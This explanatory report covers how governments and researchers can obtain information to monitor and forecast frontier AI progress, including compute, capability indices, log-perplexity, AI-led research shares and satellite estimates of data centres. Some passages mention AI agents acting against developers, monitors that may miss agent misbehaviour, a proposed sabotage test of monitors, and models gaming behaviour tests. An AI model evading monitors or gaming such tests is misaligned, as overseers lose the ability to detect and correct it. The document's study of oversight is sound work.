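# Access to the information needed to monitor and forecast frontier AI development

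## What outsiders need to know about frontier AI, and who holds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level, and there are only a handful, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nearly all information about how fast the models improve starts out inside those companies, such as how much computing a model took, how it scored on tests, what its unreleased successor can already do, and how much of the research is now done by AI. Governments, researchers and the public learn some of this when a company publishes it and infer some more, but they don't have the rest.

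The gap between what developers and outsiders know has become a practical problem for policy. Developers now use their models to help build the next ones, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Nobody can hold companies to a slower pace without a way to measure it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a November post, which ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the rate because most of the research happens inside the frontier developers.

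### The basic terms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides AI development into three technical inputs, plus the skilled people who manage them. Data is the material a model learns from, such as text from the internet. Algorithms are the coded instructions that specify a model's structure and how it learns. Compute, short for computing power, in practice means thousands of specialised chips in a data centre.

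Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed, in operations per second, is a separate quantity with a similar abbreviation, FLOPS.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises as methods improve. One example is the Transformer, the model design used by GPT-4 and its relatives. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, but the design used both far more efficiently to produce capable models. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If a developer doubles its training compute and its methods become three times as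 efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold, but an outsider counting chips would see only the doubling.

An internal model is one that its developer has trained, and may already be using, but has not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026, and its staff were using internal models in their own research. Such a model can do harm even if it is never released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* about rogue use by people inside the company and about AI agents that act against their developer's intentions.

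### Monitoring and forecasting

Monitoring means finding out what exists and what developers are doing now, while forecasting means working out what will exist and when. A disclosure rule that helps with one may do very little for the other, even though both draw on the same companies' data.

Monitoring requires current information with no important gaps. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, published by the news site Transformer, gives the example of a company learning that its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon. Biosecurity experts and officials need that fact immediately and can act on it without a trend line. A monitor therefore needs a list of existing models, including internal ones, with results from tests for dangerous abilities and a record of incidents. Monitoring also has to be continuous. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone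 and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes.

A forecaster can use older data but needs a lot of it, measured the same way each time. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to past capability scores, including a straight line for steady progress and a hyperbola for accelerating progress, and checked how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. A single score, however accurate, would not have been enough to fit a curve. Forecasters also want to know the inputs to AI development, such as compute. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, wanted developers to give the government capability tests to show what a new model might do and compute figures to show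 where development was heading.

Developers are in a far better position to forecast than anyone else, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a clear demonstration. OpenAI wanted to know in advance what GPT-4's loss would be, loss being a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Its researchers trained much smaller models by the same methods and fitted the formula

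L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute rises, and c is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the big training run began, and it came out very close.

The same approach also predicted GPT-4's performance on a test of programming ability, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one task, performance had been getting worse as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

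This result is of limited use to outsiders because OpenAI's charts scale compute so that GPT-4 equals 1. Readers can see how well the curve fits, but they can't tell how many FLOP any point represents, so they can't work out how many chips or dollars it corresponds to.

If internal models are left out, a monitor misses them and a forecaster may get the whole trend wrong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives an example from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. From public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old rate, but he says that reading no longer fits when the internal models are included.

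### Who holds the facts

Developers have most of the information outsiders need, and they have it early. Mulani and Whittlestone observe that a company has to budget for compute, so it knows how much a model will use before training starts. Companies also run tests for their own purposes throughout development.

Chip makers and cloud companies have narrower information, mostly about compute. Sastry and colleagues regard compute as the input that outsiders can most easily detect and count, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and few firms make the chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to track. A cloud company can tell how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but those figures don't show how well the customer's methods use them. This limitation now looks more serious than it did in 2024. The Indian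 Express reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, so outsiders tracking only compute would have missed the change.

Governments have their own classified intelligence and whatever companies tell them in confidence. Some also get to try models early. In the months after GPT-4's release, three leading developers promised the UK government "early access" to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone thought this useful but insufficient, because officials can't learn everything about a model by using it, may lack the skill to run some of the tests, and would get access only after training was over.

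Outside evaluators also hold some of this information. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used those models themselves, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. Evaluators may know more than any government official, but they can't disclose all of it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

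### What each user would do with them

Legislators deciding whether a problem needs a law at all can use fairly coarse facts, provided the facts are reliable. In September 2026, METR's president made that case to a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*.

Regulators and security officials need more detail. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest that standards bodies could use compute and capability figures to decide which models fall under a rule, and that security advisers could use them to plan for misuse. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need the information to know when to restrain AI development, which they should do before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. It adds that they need to know about progress in other countries.

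Forecasters would use the same figures to estimate when AI will advance and how quickly, and legislators and regulators would rely on those estimates. The public has a claim to this information too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", a line quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls for more transparency as AI begins to build itself*.

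Rival firms would use the information to see how far ahead or behind they are and, if it is detailed enough, to copy what works. Foreign states are harder to classify because they may want to pass methods to their own companies, steal a model, or only find out whether they are in danger. Governments can reasonably track AI abroad, and Whittlestone and Clark recommend comparing countries' strengths in AI, but any government that does this is itself a foreign state to the countries it tracks.

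### From open publication to secrecy

Until GPT-4, developers disclosed compute and design details when they released a large model, according to Mulani and Whittlestone. In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". By that October, leading companies in general had become more secretive and were giving the same two reasons, according to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). Companies also became less consistent about publishing safety results. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card (the document that describes a model's tests and risks), as Transformer noted. Stanford HAI's *Transparency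 in AI is on the Decline* (2025) found that the industry was still withholding key information that December.

In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should measure AI development themselves. Governments used inflation figures to guide economic policy, the two wrote, but relied on occasional meetings of experts for AI, which was too slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted the state to set the questions, own the core data and train its own staff. Otherwise, they predicted, the information gap would widen, new systems would surprise policymakers, and rushed lawmaking would follow. The reaction to ChatGPT fit that prediction, and Mulani and Whittlestone later called it hasty and panicked. The 2021 plan relied mostly on public material, though: research papers, test results, compute estimates based on those papers, and products anyone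 could buy. Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property. Less than two years later OpenAI stopped publishing much of that material, and Whittlestone's proposal with Mulani asked developers to share compute figures and test results privately, starting before training began.

### The central difficulty

Going back to open publication would be simpler, but facts that help the public see danger may also help competitors go faster. McCandlish gave this as the reason for Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment. In the post that ETV Bharat carried, he wrote that explaining exactly what drove the company's acceleration would be commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's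 work harder to check.

That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the opposite decision about a different fact, the company's pretraining loss. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) OpenAI published its record of this loss going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Pachocki admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his own company's curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

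These decisions are more consistent than they look. A rival could use an account of what caused a speed-up to reproduce it, whereas a loss curve only shows how far OpenAI has got. Loss curves might be enough for outsiders who only want to monitor the pace of development. Forecasters also need to know what caused a speed-up, because whether it will continue depends on the cause. So the facts that forecasters most need are probably among those that developers have the best reason to withhold.

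Having a trusted reviewer see everything and publish a verdict isn't enough either. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for that. Reviewers have no settled methods to apply, and standards can't develop from judgments that nobody else can examine. The company also chooses what to redact, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or a commercial lead. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained to Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

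Demanding more information can also backfire, because a developer that expects trouble from a bad test result has a reason not to run the test. Mulani and Whittlestone therefore considered promising companies limits on how officials could use what they reported, and possibly some protection from liability.

People designing rules of access must first choose which measurements are worth requesting. They then need to find out how much public evidence already reveals, since a developer loses little by confirming a figure that outsiders can estimate well. Where outsiders can't make good estimates, they can test the models, require developers to report, or send reviewers into the companies, with each method exposing more than the one before. The designers must then decide what to withhold and from whom, and find ways to check the reports without revealing the secrets in them. Applying all of this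 between rival states comes last, because neither state can rely on the other's laws or trust its statements.

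## Choosing which measurements to ask for

Anyone following AI development from outside wants to know how fast capability is growing, what drives the growth, how much of it is due to AI, and what could slow it down. No single figure covers all of this, and a company can report an accurate figure that doesn't measure what its readers want to know.

Several organisations have drawn up lists of what to ask for. In September 2026, Anthropic published its three proposed measurements with a snapshot of its own results, and warned that the numbers would shift if companies agreed to slow down together. In October, METR proposed ways to keep the public better informed about the risk of humans losing control of AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has the longest list. It proposes 14 measurements and discusses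 how hard each would be to collect and how sensitive to share. It advises reading several together, since each has weaknesses that another may make up for.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the obvious measurement to ask for first, because developers know it precisely and outsiders can partly check it. It shows the scale of a developer's effort, but not how much capability that effort produced.

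Effective compute E, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A, fills that gap. Taking logarithms gives

log E = log C + log A

so the two growth rates simply add up. Epoch AI, using data up to 2024, described the compute behind frontier models as growing about fourfold a year since 2018. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At those rates effective compute grows 4 × 6 = 24 times a year. In doublings, that is 2 a year from compute and about 2.6 from efficiency. An observer who sees only compute therefore sees log 4 / log 24, or 44%, of the growth. (A log scale makes sense here because each further step in capability has tended to take a multiple of the previous compute.)

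An observer who tracks only compute misses more of the growth when research speeds up. Suppose AI doubled the pace of efficiency gains, so that two years of gains came in one. Efficiency would then rise 36-fold a year and effective compute 144-fold, while compute still rose fourfold. The observer would see only 28% of the growth on a log scale, and the compute chart would look the same as before. Something like this may already be happening. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee who goes by Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, said that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

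Efficiency is harder to report because nobody can measure it directly. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute it takes to reach the same test score this year and last year. If it takes half as much this year, efficiency has doubled. A regulator therefore needs compute figures and test scores for several models. The result will depend on the test, since a new method might save a lot of compute on programming but very little on another task.

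A developer can also lower its reported training compute without using less compute. It might train a very large model, use that model to generate training data for a smaller one, and report only the smaller run. A useful definition of training compute has to state which stages count, including reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) and generating artificial data.

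Companies also use a lot of compute on experiments, most of which never lead to a finished model. Measuring this compute helps to work out what caused a speed-up. After ruling out training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, METR thought AI was responsible for most of it. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be true, because the extra money may have gone into experiments and staff instead of larger training runs. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of spending would require data on experiment compute over time and the number of researchers. The public can't settle the matter from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the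 evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's September figures include a breakdown of compute. During the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of its research and development compute went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). For work led by AI, the share was about 12%, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *אנתרופיק מציגה*. These percentages are useful, but they don't show whether total compute doubled. A single week may also be unusual, and a company that knows in advance which week it will report can change how it uses compute that week. The company also decides what counts as safety, and some work, such as testing a new model for flaws, serves both safety and the product.

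### One score from many benchmarks

Tracking how fast capability grows requires a measure that lasts, and individual benchmarks don't last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts that models went from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Once scores are that high, the test can't distinguish a good model from a better one.

A capabilities index gets round this by stitching many benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues' method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), treats a model's score on a benchmark as the result of three unknown numbers:

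score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

In this formula, C is the model's capability (above, it meant compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce a table of scores. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests that link them. An old model and a new one can therefore be placed on the same scale, even if the old model would score zero on every current test.

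On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and a = 0.1, a model with capability 140 scores 50%, and one with capability 150 scores 73%. Models at 170 and 180 are just as far apart, but they score 95% and 98%, so a small error in either score becomes a large error in estimated capability. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, and its estimates are least certain for the newest models, which people most want to know about. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4.

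Epoch AI estimates that frontier progress on this index sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, so the range for Gemini 3 Pro spans more than five months of progress at the faster rate. METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete shows a smaller speed-up later that year. The second result may only weakly confirm the first, because both measures rely on tasks with clear right answers. Companies were by then investing heavily in reinforcement learning, which works best on such tasks, so some of the shared acceleration may be specific to tasks of this kind.

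Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, partly from internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Estimates of how much AECI growth has sped up also depend heavily on where the analysis places the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two of Anthropic's estimates. If the trend breaks at the model Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it breaks at the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends on the two months up to Mythos Preview. Someone could use the same data to alarm people by quoting 4.28 or to reassure them by quoting 1.86.

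A developer can also raise its index score by leaving out weak results, training on material that resembles the tests, or trying several setups and reporting the best. Cotra makes a related complaint that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the tests of whether they behave as intended. The best protection is to ask for the individual benchmark scores, with dates and test settings, so that others can fit the index themselves.

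### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

Log-perplexity, the pretraining loss that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026, doesn't depend on anyone writing harder tests. The tester gives a model text from outside its training data and records the probability p that the model assigned to each actual next token, a short chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over all the tokens. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to about 47%.

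The values OpenAI published come from its main test set, which is the company's internal code. Pachocki linked these values to the abilities that appeared at each stage.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Linked capability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning, which led to reasoning models |
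| below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | A later upgrade | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki expects something important in that range but doesn't know what, and he concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. A forecaster can therefore extend the curve and still not know what a model further along it will do.

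The curve falls steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks that could change quickly. After the sudden run of mathematical results, he considers a similar run of advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

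He therefore proposes that developers agree on a common capability limit, measured by log-perplexity and other figures, and commit not to exceed it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the current tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Once they reached the milestone, the developers would set the next limit.

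Pachocki admits that log-perplexity has four weaknesses. First, developers use different test sets and training data, which makes their results difficult to compare. Second, log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Third, it doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering log-perplexity. Fourth, its lowest possible value is unknown. It can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable, and as models approach the minimum, smaller and smaller improvements in log-perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

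The third weakness seems the most serious for a limit. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. A limit slightly below GPT-4's value might not have stopped GPT-5.2. Agreeing to one would also have given companies a reason to put even more of their effort into the stages it didn't cover. Mowshowitz also doubts that lower log-perplexity explains the jump in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at once.

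Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risk, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because OpenAI used a small amount of held-out data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, and the published values may not correct for that.

Log-perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.8 per token, and another divides it into 200 longer tokens with an average error of 1.0. Both have a total error of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the first has the better log-perplexity. Dividing total error by the text's length in bytes corrects for this, and the result is called bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this measure when he published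 his company's result. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, and the comparison was fair because Microsoft used the same tokens and had OpenAI's permission to use the data.

Few other companies will get to test their models on OpenAI's private code, so comparing companies requires a shared test set. Somebody must keep that set out of everyone's training data, because a model that has seen the text will predict it too well. Tracking one developer over time only requires the developer to keep using the same text and method.

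### How much of the work AI does

None of the measurements so far shows how much of the research is done by AI. Anthropic's September figures include an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, based on a rating scale from Epoch AI. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, it does at least large parts under close direction. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

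The 26% depends heavily on how Anthropic divides its research into tasks and how much weight it gives each one. A thousand small bug fixes and one decision about what to train next could count as 1,001 tasks or as two. Anthropic believes that other developers could produce the same index from their own data and have a third party validate it. This would help, provided the third party checks the list of tasks as well as the ratings.

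Anthropic also reported on how it supervises its AI agents, around 30,000 of which are doing research and engineering at any one time. It proposes measuring how much of their activity its monitors cover, how long review takes and how often the monitors flag something. Infobae reported that the monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The rate could be that low because the agents rarely misbehave or because the monitors miss most of their misbehavior. It therefore means little without the result of a test that could distinguish the two. Chan and colleagues suggest one in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage research in a test environment and counts how often the monitors catch it.

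### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

The most quoted figures about AI's contribution concern code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

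To see why, suppose that coding takes a share f of a researcher's time and AI makes it s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The researcher's overall speed rises by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding took up half the job's time and is now eight times faster, the whole job is 1.78 times faster. Even instant coding would only make the job twice as fast, because the other half (choosing questions, waiting for experiments, working out what the results mean) would still take as long.

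Under the same formula, if researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, their code output would have risen only 1.78 times, in step with the research, but it rose eightfold. Something else must have changed, and there are two main candidates. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, takes the rise as evidence for one of them, that extra code can substitute for other work. For instance, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking carefully to choose one. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output.

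Alternatively, the lines may be worth less. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes this argument about an earlier figure. AI lets people produce large amounts of low-value code with little effort, which raises AI's share of the code much more than it raises useful output. The author guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic reports that staff have used Claude for clean-up and exploratory tools they would otherwise never have got round to, which gives the argument some support. Such work has value, but presumably less than the work they had been putting first. The dispute is about the quality of the extra code, which a line count doesn't measure. A line count is also very easy to inflate once anyone is watching it.

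Companies can instead ask their staff how much AI increases their output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By the time of METR's assessment, users of the company's best internal model were reporting about twelve times, according to The Indian Express, while Anthropic's capabilities index was growing only 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures needn't conflict, since a person can be twelve times faster at tasks that don't limit the company's progress. But using twelve as the speed-up in AI progress would greatly overstate it.

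Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A survey that a government relies on should therefore ask about value and keep the same wording from year to year. It should also be anonymous, because employees know what answer their company would like, which may be a high estimate before a stock market listing and a low one before a vote on regulation.

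Experiments in which people do similar tasks with and without AI would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. People who rely on AI every day have good reason to avoid the half of the experiment that forbids it, and if they drop out, the result understates the benefit. METR (2026) had similar selection problems and suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

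### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's objection applies to nearly everything above that uses benchmark scores. Forecasters have used these scores to estimate how long a task AI can complete, measured in human working time. Among the models that METR tested, the task length completed at an 80% success rate doubled with about every five points on Epoch AI's index. If that pattern continued, current models would complete tasks of many hours at the same success rate. OpenAI and Google have now published their models' results on their own researchers' real work, and Naam finds that the models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times too long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

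Part of the gap comes from a difference in units. METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but Naam acknowledges that a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's task lengths reflect their own specialists' speed, allowing for the full factor of ten leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold, which is at most two doublings. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, so at that pace the remaining gap would delay a forecast by no more than about eight months.

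The 80% threshold also makes models look worse at real work. Some requests fail whatever their length, because the instructions are vague or a tool breaks. If 15% fail for such reasons, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on short tasks. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for this, which is why it is higher than the one the company reported, but it is uncertain how large the adjustment should be.

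His claim about growth matters more, because if the real-work figure is growing slowly, forecasts based on benchmarks will become less accurate every year. The evidence for his claim is so far limited to a few months at one company, and the tasks may have changed over that period. People give a better assistant harder and vaguer jobs, which lowers its success rate on tasks of any given length even as it improves. Anthropic similarly warns that its own success rates can fluctuate as workloads change.

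Still, Naam has identified a real weakness. METR itself cautioned that the acceleration it found at Anthropic might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The sensible response is to ask every developer for success rates on real work, by task length, and to have people grade each new model on a fixed sample of old tasks. If the success rate on the old tasks climbs while the overall rate stays flat, the work has become harder and the models are still improving.

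### What could slow progress down

Outsiders know least about bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of any significant one at Anthropic, but as Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic redacted the analysis.

In June, Anthropic named some possible constraints on AI development. If Claude writes code faster than people can review it, human review becomes the constraint. Chips or electricity might run short. Or AI might remain poor at judging which problems are worth working on. Each of these suggests something to measure. Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their time, which would show whether reviewing takes up more of their day but would raise privacy concerns. They would also track compute as a share of research spending, since a rising share could mean that machines are replacing researchers. It could also mean that chips have become more expensive, so the share is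 hard to interpret without chip prices.

Judgement is harder to measure, but Anthropic has tried. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative than either score, and outside judges could repeat the test.

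A regulator that can make only a few requests should probably begin with benchmark scores for every model, including internal ones, and log-perplexity on a fixed text. These track the pace of progress and reveal little about methods. Total compute for training and for experiments would come next, along with research headcount, because without them nobody can separate AI's contribution from that of a bigger budget. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the breakdown of compute confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. The regulator can leave out lines of code. For the other measurements, it should set the definitions before the first report and require companies to recalculate earlier figures whenever a definition changes, because otherwise a company could produce almost any trend it likes by changing the definitions each year.

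## Estimating from public evidence

Outsiders can estimate some of the compute figures without a developer's consent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogued more than 500 AI supercomputers from public data. The largest had over 100,000 chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city, which makes it hard to hide. Estimating how much of that hardware was used for a particular model is much harder, and in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that outsiders' estimates had mostly been too high.

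### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how researchers find and measure them. The search often starts with a news story. After learning that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Seen from above, an AI data centre, unlike a warehouse, has large cooling units on or around it, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

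The cooling units are the most useful of these. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity to remove heat is a good guide to the power inside. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that it could predict a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

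where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other things, such as lighting. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, from which the model predicted 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit works out at about 212 MW. Most estimates are rougher than that. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

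The next step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the server and the networking, and a typical value is 1.74. At that value, 100 MW would run about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. The researchers often don't know which chips a building contains, so they infer the type from estimates of which companies own which chips, allowing a few months between sale and installation. To compare sites, they convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

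Permits and company reports help fill gaps in estimates of data centre capacity. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a US data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and size of its generators. Applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name. MISO, a US grid operator, has reported large new demands for power, many of them from data centres. Some companies volunteer details. Crusoe, which worked on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in a corporate report. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity of each Abilene building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

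Permits and construction also let forecasters see a year or more ahead, although plans change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of a Wisconsin site in January 2025. Estimates from public evidence can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI at first misidentified the type of cooling unit at the same site and got 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size.

Satellite images can also show that a company has overstated a data center's capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, images of the site indicated only 350 MW of cooling.

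### Horinger and Colossus 2

By early November 2026, Colossus 2 had grown to about 1.11 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, the most of any AI data centre in the world, according to iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). That month Epoch AI compared it with Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, about which Huawei had said much less publicly.

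*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's IT power from its cooling equipment. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has very few cooling towers, so the researchers assumed it held no powerful AI chips and left it out. The other two had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Estimates from the substation and the backup generators were similar, at 304 MW and 230 MW respectively, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

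A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers looked for signs of use. They saw water vapour above cooling towers and coloured ghost images of fan blades, which meant the fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also cites cars parked outside one building. On this evidence, three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI also cut its power figures by about a quarter, because only 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area were reportedly occupied. This left an estimated 170 MW in operation.

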